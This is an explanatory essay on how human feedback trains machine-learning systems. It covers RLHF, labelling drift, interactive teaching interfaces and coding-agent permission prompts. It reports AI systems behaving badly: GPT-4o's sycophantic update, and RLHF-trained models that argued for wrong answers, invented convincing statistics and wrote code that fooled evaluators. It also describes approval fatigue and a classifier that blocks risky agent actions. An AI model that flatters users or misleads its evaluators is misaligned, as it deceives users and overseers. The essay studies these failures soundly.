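The shared error in the earlier example, preferring a confident wrong answer, does more damage once a model is trained to satisfy evaluators who make it. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, distinguish three rewards. The first is what the developers want, such as a correct answer. The second is a human evaluator's judgement, usually made under time pressure. The third is the automatic score used in training, which imitates human judgements and so can reproduce their faults. A model that raises its automatic score may also win higher human ratings without getting closer to what the developers want. In one of their examples, a model trained on a score learned from users' upvotes wrote longer answers of lower quality.

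Sycophancy is a familiar form of this problem. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes it as the pursuit of human approval, often through flattery or agreement. One example is the update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that OpenAI finished rolling out on 25 April 2025. The updated model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

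OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the company combined several reward signals in training, for things like correctness, safety and whether users liked the answers. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI believed that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

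A made-up example shows how this can happen even if each signal is useful. Suppose an honest answer scores 1.0 on the main signal and 0.2 with users, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the main signal has a weight of 0.8 and user feedback 0.2, the honest answer wins by 0.84 to 0.66. If each has a weight of 0.5, the flattering answer wins by 0.75 to 0.60 with the same scores.

Before the release, some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, although none specifically reported sycophancy. The company's standard evaluations looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new model. OpenAI had no deployment test for sycophancy, and it went ahead because of the positive user results, a decision it later called wrong. It changed the model's instructions on the Sunday after the release and began withdrawing the update the next day, 28 April.

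The trial was not an independent check, because it measured much the same thing as the new reward signal. If users reward agreement during training, they will probably also prefer the more agreeable model in a test. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. A user can rate an answer as soon as it appears, but may learn only weeks later whether it was good advice.

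The account is OpenAI's own early assessment and does not measure how much each change contributed. It is strong evidence that a major developer released a model that had become too agreeable, but weaker evidence that the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings were the main reason.

### Are the models more convincing or just wrong?

Wen and colleagues tried to measure the effect directly by having people evaluate models before and after RLHF. In one task, the model answered a two-choice question about a long passage and gave an argument for its answer. Thirty-five evaluators, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes to decide whether the answer was right. In the other task, ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge a program written by the model, and could run it on their own tests. Evaluators earned more for correct decisions and did not know which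 model they were judging.

The researchers trained the question-answering model in two ways, each with a different reward model. One reward model had learned from judgements of similar arguments, and the other from general preferences on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare models. For programming, they had too few human judgements to fit a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests for its problem. They chose this rule because evaluators in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests.

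| | Questions, task-specific reward | Questions, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in human approval (percentage points) | +6.0 | +9.4 | +14.3 |
| Evaluators' errors, before and after RLHF | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs accepted as correct, before and after | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three settings, but the models were hardly any more accurate. The trained question-answering models argued for wrong answers more consistently and invented more convincing evidence, including statistics. The trained programming model wrote code that was hard to read, so evaluators had to rely on their own tests, which its faulty programs often passed. One such program passed 26.8% of the full set of tests. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% but failed the evaluator's first test.

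The evaluators had a difficult job even before RLHF. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or word fragments, far more than most people can read in three minutes. Their initial error rates on the questions were above 40%, not far from guessing. The results therefore apply more to raters who cannot check an answer properly than to experts with plenty of time. The models were also small and from 2023, so the percentages are no guide to 2026 models.

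In 2026, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll raised a more serious objection in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They reviewed the code and reported major bugs that made the training unrealistic and especially easy for a model to exploit. After correcting the bugs in one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claims. A commenter in the forum discussion *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF* says Wen defends the setup as realistic, but the commenter was not persuaded.

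As a check, Wen and colleagues trained models directly on correctness. Those models became more accurate, and they misled evaluators far less often when they were wrong. This suggests that the basic training procedure worked, but the check did not use the reward models, so it would not reveal a fault in them.

The evaluators did accept more wrong answers, but the bugs cast doubt on whether ordinary RLHF would have produced those answers. The experiment is therefore better evidence that a model trained on a poor imitation of people's judgement can mislead them than that standard training usually produces models that do.

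### Comparing groups instead of pairs

If raters make mistakes because they see too little, a better interface might help. Kompatscher and colleagues designed one for simulated robots. It arranges all the robot's recent behaviours in a circular chart, with similar ones next to each other. The user selects two groups, watches their clips side by side and says which group is better. The program can also suggest groups on which several copies of the reward model disagree.

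Each group judgement produces several pairwise preferences. If one group has six clips and the other four, the program creates six pairs, enough to include every clip at least once. When the researchers had it create every possible pair (24 in this example), the robots often got stuck in mediocre behaviour.

Ten people with at least a year's experience of reinforcement learning used both this interface and ordinary pairwise comparison to teach a one-legged robot to hop forwards. They had 21 minutes with each. Participants gave 86.7% more preferences with the group interface, and 10.8% of the preferences they gave with it were wrong by the task's true reward, compared with 12.8% for pairwise comparison. Robots trained with the group interface earned an average reward of 1,043, compared with 648 for pairwise comparison, and seven of the ten participants got a better robot with the group interface.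 But with so few participants, the difference in reward was not statistically significant.

The 86.7% counts the pairs that the program generated, so it doesn't mean that people made that many more judgements. If someone misjudges two groups, all the pairs generated from that judgement may be wrong together, but the Bradley–Terry formula treats them as independent observations.

Kompatscher and colleagues also report a 69% improvement in a simulation, but their simulated user had access to the true rewards and used them to choose which groups to compare. When they limited every method to the same number of preferences, the advantage over pairwise comparison was no longer significant.

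Participants liked having an overview and more control, but found the interface harder to use and more mentally demanding. Kompatscher and colleagues recommend it for fewer than 200 behaviours at a time and doubt that the chart would scale to language models. Text also takes longer to review, because a person can see at a glance that six robots have fallen over but has to read six essays one by one.

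### Where the parallel with teaching breaks down

The robot study was still a form of interactive teaching. The system retrained after every three minutes of feedback, and participants could see what the new robot did before they chose their next comparisons. Raters of language models usually can't do this, and many of them teach the same learner.

When there are many raters, disagreement can come from different preferences as well as inconsistent judgments. Suppose 60% of raters always want short answers and 40% always want long ones. The Bradley–Terry formula gives short answers a lead of ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, the same as for a single rater who slightly prefers short answers and chooses them 60% of the time. Training on that score pushes the model towards short answers for everyone. More attention from the raters would not correct this, because each of them already has a firm preference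 and applies it consistently.

Some problems from the earlier experiments are less serious with language models. If a model receives one score and the episode ends, it cannot keep collecting praise the way an agent can by walking in circles. Comparisons also protect against the changing standards seen in the teachers of virtual dogs. If a rater becomes stricter over time, both answers in a pair seem worse, and the choice between them can stay the same. A thumbs-up button lacks this protection because the rater judges only one answer.

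Raters lose the chance to correct their own teaching. A designer using Crayons could see that she had labelled too little of the hand and paint more of it, but a rater who keeps choosing confident answers does not see a later model become confident about things it doesn't know. Only the developers see this, so they take over the job of watching what the model learns and adjusting its training. In the GPT-4o case, expert testers did the watching, and the company overruled their doubts.

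Raters may still try to teach the model. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite studies by Treiman and colleagues in which people changed their answers when they believed the answers would be used to train an AI system, sometimes overriding their own judgement to instil a norm they wanted it to follow. Fitting a reward model to such answers treats them as plain statements of preference. The raters will probably never interact with the trained system, and they cannot find out what it learned from their answers.

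## Do people know what they want to teach before they begin?

People often work out what they want while they are teaching, so their earlier answers may no longer match it. The learners in the experiments described earlier, however, all have a fixed target, even when the teacher describes it badly. An oracle gives the same answer whenever the learner asks, and a reward model treats choices from the first day and the last as evidence of the same preferences.

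People's idea of what they want to teach can change as they label examples, a problem that Kulesza, Amershi and colleagues (2014) named concept evolution in *Structured Labeling for Facilitating Concept Evolution in Machine Learning*. For example, someone labelling web pages as "about travel" may not decide whether a page selling suitcases counts until one turns up. The decision can make some earlier labels wrong, even though the person gave them in good faith. *Machine Teaching* (2017) lists concept evolution among the problems that traditional machine learning does not address. Sometimes the categories don't exist at the start, and *The Exploratory Labeling Assistant* describes a tool for analysts who have to invent them as they read.

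### What a change of mind does to a classifier

In an invented example, a support worker labels 40 messages as urgent or not urgent. At first she labels a message urgent if it reports a fault or asks for a same-day answer. After 25 messages she realises that people ask for same-day answers about almost anything, so she narrows "urgent" to faults, but she doesn't go back to the earlier messages.

| Kind of message | First 25 messages | Last 15 messages | What she means now |
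|---|---|---|---|
| Reports a fault | 5, labelled urgent | 3, labelled urgent | Urgent |
| Asks for a same-day answer | 8, labelled urgent | 4, labelled not urgent | Not urgent |
| Anything else | 12, labelled not urgent | 8, labelled not urgent | Not urgent |

Suppose the classifier can distinguish only these three kinds of message and gives each kind the label she has used for it most often. It will call every same-day request urgent, because she labeled eight of the 12 that way. It then agrees with 36 of her 40 labels, for a measured accuracy of 90%, but it is right about only 28 messages, or 70%, by her present definition. A classifier that followed her present definition perfectly would agree with only 32 of the labels and score 80%, so anyone choosing by the score would pick the worse classifier.

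Testing the classifier on the last 15 of the 40 messages would reveal the problem, since it agrees with only 11 of those labels (73%). Testing it on messages held back at random wouldn't, because they would have the same mixture of old and new labels as the messages used for training.

Eight of her labels contradict her current definition. Eight careless mistakes spread evenly over the three kinds of message would do less harm, because most labels for each kind would still be right. The classifier would then be correct about all 40 messages, although its measured accuracy would be only 80%. Her change of definition has the opposite effect and makes the classifier look more accurate than it is.

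She can fix the classifier by relabelling three of the old same-day requests, which leaves five "urgent" labels against seven. If she only labels new messages, she needs five more same-day requests to outnumber the old labels. At the rate these requests have been arriving, she would have to label about 17 more messages.

### How consistently people label

*Better Machine Learning Through Data* (Amershi, 2016), a talk that covers the work with Kulesza, describes a study in which nine machine-learning experts labelled the same 200 pages twice, four weeks apart. On average, they gave 81.7% of the pages the same label both times, so they changed their minds about roughly 37 pages each.

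Careless mistakes should move about as many pages into a category as out of it. In a test of symmetry, the two numbers differed significantly for six of the nine experts, which suggests that their standard had shifted. This doesn't show that the second set of labels was better, or that the change happened while they were labelling. After four weeks, some of them may just have forgotten their earlier standard.

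*I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (October 2026), a study of contrasts such as "X rather than Y" in research papers, shows why the direction of the changes matters. Two annotators each labelled 80 items a second time without knowing which items were repeats. They kept 61 and 67 of their labels (76% and 84%), close to the figure for the nine experts. But the first annotator moved three items into the category "annoying" and four out of it, which looks like ordinary wavering over borderline cases.

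The second annotator moved two items into "annoying" and none out, too few changes for any test to detect a direction. Their standard may still have changed. The share of items from 2026 papers that they found annoying was flat within each batch but rose from 5.6% in one batch to 10.0% in the next, which they labelled on a different day. A developer therefore can't tell from a consistency score alone whether the labeller's idea of the category has changed.

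In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026), people labelling the sentiment of tweets sped up from about 20 seconds per label to under nine, and they disagreed more about "negative" and "neutral" in the later batches. Haste doesn't seem to be the reason, because they spent about as long on the tweets they disagreed about as on those they agreed about. They may have come to understand "negative" differently from one another, but the disagreement doesn't show whose understanding changed, and boredom could have had a similar effect.

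### Postponing the decision

Kulesza and colleagues proposed structured labelling, which lets people sort items into their own groups within the main categories. Amershi illustrates it with the question "Is this a cat?". A labeller who is unsure about a cat poster can put it in a group tagged "cat poster" and add later posters to it. If the labeller then decides that posters don't count, they can move the whole group to "not cat". People can also merge or split groups. An assisted version recommends a group for each new item and shows similar items for comparison.

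The support worker in the invented example could have kept same-day requests in their own group and moved all eight at once. With only two buttons, she would have to remember that she had labelled such messages differently, and then find them. Undo and a history of earlier models also make it easier to change one's mind.

According to Amershi, people preferred structured labelling to traditional labelling. They also labelled more consistently with it and revised their labels significantly more. The better consistency suggests that they were revising to repair old decisions rather than out of confusion. Making and rearranging groups takes time, but Amershi doesn't report how much, or by how much consistency improved. Someone with thousands of simple items to label may reasonably prefer traditional labelling.

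*Garbage In, Garbage Out?* (2019) took a related precaution when difficult cases forced a revision of its labelling scheme about halfway through a round. It changed the scheme only where the earlier labels could carry over, usually by merging several narrow labels into a broader one. For instance, it combined separate labels for whether annotators' instructions contained definitions and whether they contained examples. Splitting a broad label into narrower ones would have meant reading everything again, because a broad label doesn't record which narrow one applied.

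### Musicians who changed their goals

In the labelling studies, people changed their minds as they saw more items. A teacher can also change their mind after seeing what the learner does. Fiebrink, Cook and Trueman (2011), in *Human Model Evaluation in Interactive Supervised Learning*, observed this with the Wekinator, which learns to turn gestures into sounds. The user makes a gesture, tells the program which sound goes with it, trains a model in a few seconds, and plays the result.

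Twenty-one students built two instruments each for a course assignment. Ten said they had learned to give clearer examples, such as tilting a motion sensor all the way instead of halfway. Some also learned to record similar numbers of examples for each extreme, which nobody had taught them. Twelve changed their minds about which gestures to use, either because the model had failed to learn the original ones or because it did something useful with a new one. Most of the seven composers in a separate study started without fixed gestures. They chose a few sounds they liked, attached each to a gesture, and explored what happened in between.

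A professional cellist had a more definite goal. She wanted classifiers that would recognise her bowing from sensors in the bow, but one of them kept confusing two strokes, spiccato and ricochet. The bow bounces on the string in both, but in ricochet it bounces several times in one stroke. When she re-examined her playing, she found her spiccato was too much like ricochet. She corrected it, and both the classifier and the sound of her cello improved.

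Her sessions also provide a real example of measured accuracy diverging from actual accuracy. She rated each version of a classifier from 1 to 10 after playing with it. Fiebrink and colleagues compared her ratings with cross-validation, a test that repeatedly trains a model on part of the labelled examples and checks it on the rest. In four of six tasks, versions with higher cross-validation accuracy tended to get lower ratings from her (correlations from −0.44 to −0.74). Some tasks had as few as three versions, so the exact correlations mean little, but one early training set shows how a bad model got a good score. Every example of one class had the wrong label, and a model could learn these labels easily but was useless for playing.

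### Learning or settling?

Fiebrink and colleagues regard the changes of goal as a benefit, because they helped people find something both possible to build and useful. This is fair for a musical instrument, where the performer can choose any gesture that works, but a doctor who teaches a classifier to find tumours can't leave out the kinds it classifies poorly.

One way to tell whether a teacher learned something or just settled is to ask whether they would keep the new goal if the model could meet the old one. The cellist would, since her spiccato itself sounded better. A student who found an unexpected sound and liked it would probably keep it too. But a student who gave up a gesture only because the model couldn't learn it would presumably go back to it. Fiebrink and colleagues don't say how many of the 12 students belong in each group, and some may have had both reasons.

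People can also become more ambitious. After the cellist had a classifier that recognised three bow speeds, she tried to build one for five.

Satisfaction scores can't show whether people knew what they wanted to teach before they began. The students agreed strongly that their models had learned what they wanted (an average of 4.6 out of 5), but by then many of them wanted something different than they had at the start. A system that lowered its users' expectations would also score well on this question.

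### Grading a language model

People who check the output of language models have the same difficulty. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) studied nine people who had built products with language models. Each participant received a prompt that asked GPT-3.5 to pick out up to three well-known people or things from each of 100 tweets. A program called EvalGen suggested criteria for a good answer, which participants could edit. Participants also graded answers as good or bad, and EvalGen used these grades to choose automatic checks for each criterion.

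Shankar and colleagues found that participants had to grade answers to work out the criteria they were grading by. Five of the nine wanted to add criteria after seeing new kinds of bad answer, and the same five reinterpreted criteria they already had. The researchers call these changes criteria drift.

Some of these changes look like learning. One participant had ruled out hashtags, then saw that some answers contained "#Nike" and others "Nike", and had to decide whether the name was acceptable without the symbol, which the original rule hadn't covered. Other changes look more like settling for less. Two participants began by requiring every item in an answer to be a proper noun, then noticed that the model's answers varied and wanted to require only that most items were. They might have decided that the rule was too strict for the purpose, or lowered it to what GPT-3.5 could manage.

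One of these two participants also twice marked an answer as bad without thinking it was, to stay consistent with earlier grades. A consistency test would count these grades in the participant's favour, but they gave the program wrong information about what the participant wanted.

The study had only nine participants, and they were mostly grading someone else's task. They might have started with firmer criteria for their own product. They also volunteered in response to a post about validating automatic evaluators, so they may have been unusually alert to the problem. The study is good evidence that criteria drift happens, but it doesn't establish how common it is.

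Training on comparisons can cope with a rater who simply becomes stricter, but it copes less well when the rater's criteria change. A rater who starts to notice invented references may reject an answer they would have chosen a week earlier. A reward model fitted to all the choices would treat the difference between the two judgements as noise around a single preference.

### Could better questions settle it in advance?

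Shankar and colleagues conclude that people can't fully determine their criteria before they have judged some outputs. If people draw certain distinctions only when a case calls for them, and the learner produces some of those cases, then a questionnaire completed before training can't capture them all. On this view, the teacher has to stay involved because part of the goal doesn't exist when training begins.

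The argument does not establish how long the teacher has to stay involved. Criteria might settle after an hour or two of grading, and participants had at most 40 minutes with EvalGen. Shankar and colleagues doubt that more time would settle them, because participants were adapting their criteria to the particular outputs they saw, and a new model or prompt would produce different outputs. They compare this to courts, which keep refining legal standards as new cases arrive. Their prediction is plausible, but nobody in the study graded the outputs of a second model.

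Others have tried to improve the questions instead. This takes more than writing better instructions, because complete labelling guidelines are often impractical to write, even for concepts that seem simple, as Chang, Amershi and Kamar (2017) point out in *Revolt*. Talking to experts is also slow. *Facilitating Knowledge Sharing from Domain Experts to Data Scientists* (2021) describes conversations and labelling exercises that last weeks or months and still don't produce something a developer can use directly.

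Examples and other people's reactions seem to work better. The annotators in *Annotator in the Loop* (2024) trained as a group on worked examples, and their agreement averaged 0.248 higher than in traditional crowdsourced labelling, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. In *DynamicLabels* (Park, Ko and colleagues, 2024), feedback from a crowd helped developers notice conflicts and edge cases in their sets of labels. *Revolt* uses disagreements between crowd workers to find ambiguous items and groups similar ones. This costs more at first, but a developer can later redraw the boundary between labels without collecting new data.

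These methods can show the teacher many difficult cases before training. However, agreement among annotators shows only that they share a definition, which may not be the one the developer needs. Revolt also leaves the decision about each group to a person, although it makes that decision quicker and lets the person make it later.

The EvalGen study gives some reason to doubt that good suggestions are enough. Eight of the nine participants were pleasantly surprised at how well the suggested criteria matched what they wanted, yet all five people whose criteria later changed were among those eight. Grading a few answers before choosing criteria may help more, and one participant who had skipped this step wanted EvalGen to make everyone look at 20 examples first. However, only two people graded first, and one of them still changed their criteria later.

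How much people can decide in advance depends on whether the difficult cases already exist. A company that wants to sort ten years of archived invoices can show its staff nearly every kind of invoice before training starts, and may need their help again only if the invoices change. The developers of a new coding agent have no such archive. They can ask people about the mistakes of earlier agents, but the new agent may solve a problem in a way nobody has had to judge before. Someone will then have to decide whether that solution is acceptable, even if the developers have no other reason to keep a person involved.

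## What do interfaces get wrong when they treat people as a source of labels?

An interface can make poor use of a person's judgement even when training depends on it. The simplest design shows the person an item, records a label and shows the next item. An oracle could work like this indefinitely, but people get tired of the questions, want to know how the learner is doing, sometimes give the wrong answer by accident, and often know more than a label can express.

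### A question after every example

*Designing Interactions for Robot Active Learners* (Cakmak, Chao and Thomaz, 2010) compared ways of deciding when a robot called Simon should ask its teacher questions. Twenty-four people first taught Simon about houses without it asking any questions, and only six of them narrowed its rules to the correct one. The same people then taught it three more concepts, and this time Simon could ask questions.

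In one lesson, Simon asked a question after every label. In another, it asked only when it had stopped learning anything new from the teacher's examples, or when few of the remaining pairs could add information. In a third, it waited until the teacher said, "Simon, do you have any questions?" Each question was a request to swap one piece, such as "Can you replace the bottom piece with a large pink circle?" The teacher could label the new pair or ignore the request. Simon looked for pairs on which its remaining rules were evenly split, so that either label would eliminate half the rules.

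| | No questions | After every label | Under set conditions | On request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the single correct rule | 6 of 24 | 24 of 24 | 23 of 24 | 20 of 24 |
| Examples needed to reach it | 10.7 | 8.3 | 8.4 | 9.3 |
| Final F-score | 77.8% | 100% | 98.6% | 97.5% |
| Teachers' estimate of accuracy | 88.1% | 95.3% | 94.3% | 91.4% |
| Who had control (1 = teacher, 7 = Simon) | 2.5 | 4.5 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
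| Enjoyment (out of 7) | 4.9 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 6.0 |
| Questions per lesson | 0 | 6.5 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Questions answered | | 79% | 69% | 66% |

Simon learned far more reliably when it could ask questions, and the differences between the three questioning versions were not significant. The number of examples (10.7 without questions, 8.3 with them) understates the benefit, because the 10.7 covers only the six people who succeeded without questions, while the 8.3 covers everyone. A learner that always asks the best question needs seven examples here, the first house and six more that halve the 64 remaining rules down to one, and people answering Simon's questions came close to that.

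Everyone taught the silent robot first, and each version of the robot was always paired with the same concept, so practice or an easier concept could explain some of the gain. Practice probably doesn't explain most of it, because only five of the 20 people in the on-screen experiment reached the single rule with their second concept.

The questions saved little time. Lessons took about 20 steps, including tests, in every version because people kept teaching after Simon had found the rule.

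### Did teachers know what Simon knew?

Cakmak and colleagues concluded that people overestimated the silent robot by about ten percentage points and slightly underestimated the others, but they were comparing two different measures. They asked people what percentage of future objects Simon would identify correctly, then compared the answers with its F-score. Houses are so rare among the possible pairs that a robot that never recognised one would still classify about 97% of pairs correctly, but its F-score would be zero. People's estimate of 88% for the silent robot may therefore not have been too high.

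People's behavior is better evidence. Eighteen of the 24 people stopped teaching the silent robot before it had found the single rule, but nobody stopped that early when the robot asked a question after every label.

In their review, Amershi and colleagues say that the constant questions worsened people's mental model of how Simon learned. This claim rests on comments such as "turned my brain off". The ratings don't support it. People said they had a clearer picture of what Simon knew when it asked after every label (5.1 out of 7) than when it was silent (4.1), and about as clear as with the two versions that asked less often (5.2 each). The claim and the ratings could both be true, since someone can know that a robot has nearly finished without knowing what it has learned. The study did not test whether teachers could name the rules that Simon was still considering.

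People complained mainly about control. One person found the constant questions annoying, and another felt unnecessary. When they had to choose between the two versions that asked less often, two-thirds preferred the one in which Simon waited for permission. The others said that letting Simon decide took less effort. A single setting is therefore unlikely to suit everyone. Having Simon wait for permission also had a drawback, because teachers sometimes forgot to ask whether he had any questions.

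### Why fewer questions got fewer answers

People answered a smaller share of Simon's questions when it asked fewer of them, although Cakmak and colleagues had expected the opposite. This was probably because the average question got worse. Simon could change only one piece at a time, so it sometimes needed two requests to reach a useful pair, and it learned nothing from the first. These useless requests made up about 7% of its questions when it asked after every label, and 26% when it asked only under set conditions.

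People answered about 84% of the useful questions in the first version and 87% in the second, so asking less often didn't make them less willing to help. They ignored most of the useless questions in both. Some checked by asking Simon to classify the pair it had requested, and found that it could already do so correctly. The useless questions may have made some people trust the useful ones less. One person said he could no longer be sure that Simon was asking for the right examples.

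### Approval prompts in coding agents

People who work with coding agents face a similar stream of questions. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, edits files and runs commands on the user's computer. When Anthropic published *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) in March, the agent's default settings required approval before every file change and shell command. Each answer is in effect a yes-or-no label on an action. Users answer to let the work proceed, not to teach the agent, so the comparison with Simon is about how people respond to repeated questions.

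Users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A careful reviewer would approve the same share if 97% of the actions were harmless, so this figure alone doesn't show that users have stopped reading. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. They may read plans more carefully, but plans also leave more room for disagreement than a command to list files.

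Anthropic's experiment gives stronger evidence. The company hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% among people who had seen 50 or more prompts.

The drop fits approval fatigue, in which people approve requests by habit after seeing too many. However, the testers who got through 50 prompts before the dangerous one may have been those who clicked quickly from the start. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, with no project of their own to lose, so they may have taken less care than they would at home. But they knew someone was evaluating them, which should have made them more careful.

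Simon's teachers could ignore a pointless question and carry on. A coding agent that needs permission has to wait for an answer, and the quickest way to get it working again is to approve. This may be why bad questions led Simon's teachers to stay silent and coding agents' users to approve automatically.

Many users avoid the questions altogether. Anthropic reports that 25% of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off, and that 62% of users have at some point bypassed the checks or told the program not to ask again about shell commands.

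### From approving to interrupting

People who turn off approval prompts don't necessarily stop supervising. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) reported that users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for users with 750 sessions. Yet experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn is a stretch of work that ends when the agent finishes, asks something or is interrupted.

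Anthropic interprets these figures as a change of strategy, from checking each action in advance to watching and stepping in. This is plausible, and the new strategy gives users the control over timing that most of Simon's teachers preferred. But someone who approves every step has less need to interrupt, so a higher rate of interruption doesn't show that experienced users catch more mistakes. People who stay for 750 sessions may also differ from those who leave earlier.

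People most often interrupted the agent to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of cases), which an approval prompt gives them no way to do. In another 17%, they interrupted because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

Claude Code also stops on its own to ask questions, more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. In 35% of these stops, it offered a choice between approaches. This behavior is closer to the version of Simon that asked only under certain conditions, and people are likely to have an opinion about what it asks. Anthropic used Claude to classify the reasons for both kinds of stop, and acknowledges that Claude Code may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments.

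The company's remedy for the permission prompts is a classifier that checks each action and blocks those it classifies as risky. It became the default for new sessions on several plans on 14 August 2026. It blocked 89% of the dangerous commands from the experiment. That figure doesn't account for harmless actions it would wrongly block, and it comes from the company that introduced the feature. Still, people rarely refused the commands, which is a good reason not to count an approval as proof that someone has reviewed an action.

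### Which examples to show

A teacher also needs to see what the learner gets wrong. Crayons could show its decision for every pixel of a photograph, but nobody can look through every result of a web search, so the interface has to show only a few. The selection affects what the teacher labels next and how good the learner seems.

Image search engines had begun to offer filters for simple properties, such as black-and-white images or images containing a face, but it was unclear which filters people would want. *CueFlik* (Fogarty, Tan and colleagues, 2008) let users create their own rules for the visual qualities they were looking for by training the system on images.

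Suppose a search returns 1,000 images, including 200 product photos, and the user wants only the product photos. After some training, the model picks out 130 images, of which 120 are product photos. It has wrongly included ten images and missed 80 product photos, so it has classified 91% of the collection correctly. The screen has room for 20 images.

| Images on the screen | Errors among the 20 | How the model looks |
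|---|---|---|
| The 20 most confident matches | 0 | Perfect |
| The 20 it is least certain about | 10 | No better than guessing |
| 20 chosen at random | About 2 | Mostly right |

The model is the same in every row. A user who sees only the best matches may stop too early, because none of the 80 missed photos appear among them. Many of the phone users who trained image recognisers had the same problem with their own test photographs.

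An active learner would select the uncertain images for labelling, but these images also make the model look worst. The user might abandon a good model, or keep labelling long after it has stopped improving, because there will always be 20 images that the model is least certain about. A random sample gives a fair impression of overall accuracy but contains only about four product photos, too few to show which kinds the model misses.

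*Overview-Based Example Selection in End-User Interactive Concept Learning* (Amershi, Fogarty and colleagues, 2009) describes the challenge as leaving people flexibility and control while guiding them towards examples that help the system learn. It proposes choosing examples that give the user an overview. With the product photos, an overview could include a few different kinds of image that the model accepts and a few that it rejects. A user who noticed a chair among the rejected images could label it, giving the learner an example of a kind of product it had missed.

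An overview can't replace a test of accuracy, because it over-represents unusual images by design. If an interface needs to show both how good the model is and what to teach it next, separate displays may be safer, with a random sample for judging accuracy.

### No way back

Simon's teachers had no command for taking back a label, even though one mistake can rule out the correct answer. Suppose a teacher has given the two best positive examples of a house, leaving eight possible rules. The teacher then shows an orange triangle on a square and accidentally calls it a house. A learner that keeps only the rules consistent with every label discards the four that require a pink top, including the correct one, and no later example can bring them back.

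Cakmak and colleagues anticipated such errors. Their version of Simon counted how many examples each rule fitted and kept the rules with the highest count. After the mistake, the four rules that require pink fit two of the three examples, and the four that ignore the top colour fit all three. If the teacher shows the same pair again and correctly says that it isn't a house, the two contradictory labels cancel out, because every rule fits exactly one of them. All eight rules then tie, so Simon keeps them all. Showing the pair a third time with the correct label leaves only the four rules that require pink, which Simon should have had after the original example.

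The mistake therefore requires two extra examples, and the teacher has to notice it and understand that a single correction isn't enough. With an undo command, the teacher could remove the wrong label and give the right one. In her later doctoral thesis, Cakmak reports that teachers seldom mislabelled pairs in the first trial of Simon's questions, but that each error delayed Simon's progress because Simon needed more examples to compensate.

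Undo removes the latest input, whereas a history of earlier models lets the teacher go further back. Amershi and her co-authors studied the two together in 2010. A history is useful even if every label is correct. A user training an image filter might add ten more labels and find that the results look worse, without knowing which label was responsible. A history lets them return to the earlier model and try different examples, instead of only adding more labels to a model they no longer like. But it is less useful if the interface gives them little evidence for comparing models, because they may then choose based on whatever images happen to be on the screen.

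People may need to undo what an agent has done as well as what it has learned. Anthropic had Claude classify almost a million actions by agents built on its models, and only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. If that share held in a session of 250 actions, asking people about only the irreversible ones would take two prompts instead of 250, few enough that they might well read them.

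The estimate is limited because Claude could not always tell whether an action was real or part of a simulation. A reversible action can still do harm if nobody notices it in time. Whether an action is reversible can also depend on the circumstances. For example, resetting a software project to its last saved version destroys work only if there are unsaved changes, so Anthropic's classifier now receives information about unsaved changes before it classifies such commands.

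### When people know more than a label can say

In 2007, Simone Stumpf and her colleagues asked people what they would tell a learning program, besides labels, if the interface let them. According to Amershi and colleagues, the researchers showed participants an email-sorting program's predictions with three kinds of explanation. They used paper mock-ups so that the system would look unfinished and participants would feel free to criticise it. Participants then wrote or said whatever they thought would correct the program's mistakes.

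The study produced about 500 pieces of feedback of many kinds. People had plenty to say, but because the study was done on paper, it couldn't show whether a learner would have improved by using their feedback. The researchers had also asked for suggestions, so people may have offered more than they would during ordinary use.

Cakmak describes email classifiers that accept some of this richer input. Users can change how much weight the program gives to a word, add a word it had ignored, or have it treat two consecutive words as one feature. For example, a program that treats the word "urgent" as a sign of an urgent message will misclassify many messages that say "not urgent". If the user labels these messages correctly, the program may only give "urgent" less weight in every message. If the user can make "not urgent" a feature of its own, the program can learn the difference.

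Robots can also ask people for more than labels. *Designing Robot Learners that Ask Good Questions* (Cakmak and Thomaz, 2012) distinguishes requests for labels from requests for demonstrations and questions about features. Labels are especially limited when a robot is learning a movement. If it pours a drink and asks whether it did so correctly, it can't tell from a "no" which part of the movement was wrong.

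A feature question for Simon would be "Does the colour of the top part matter for a house?" Cakmak argues that the answer can replace several labelled examples, but this depends on how good the examples would have been. After the first house, the answer reduces the 64 possible rules to 32, the same reduction as a label on a well-chosen pair. Letting the teacher volunteer the whole rule saves more examples. If the teacher gives one example and says that only the top's colour and outline and the bottom's outline matter, Simon is left with one possible rule.

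People may also care more about some mistakes than others. ManiMatrix, which Cakmak's thesis also covers, showed users a confusion matrix, a table that counts how often the classifier gives each label to items in each category. Users indicated in the table which errors they wanted more or less of, and the system adjusted the classifier to match.

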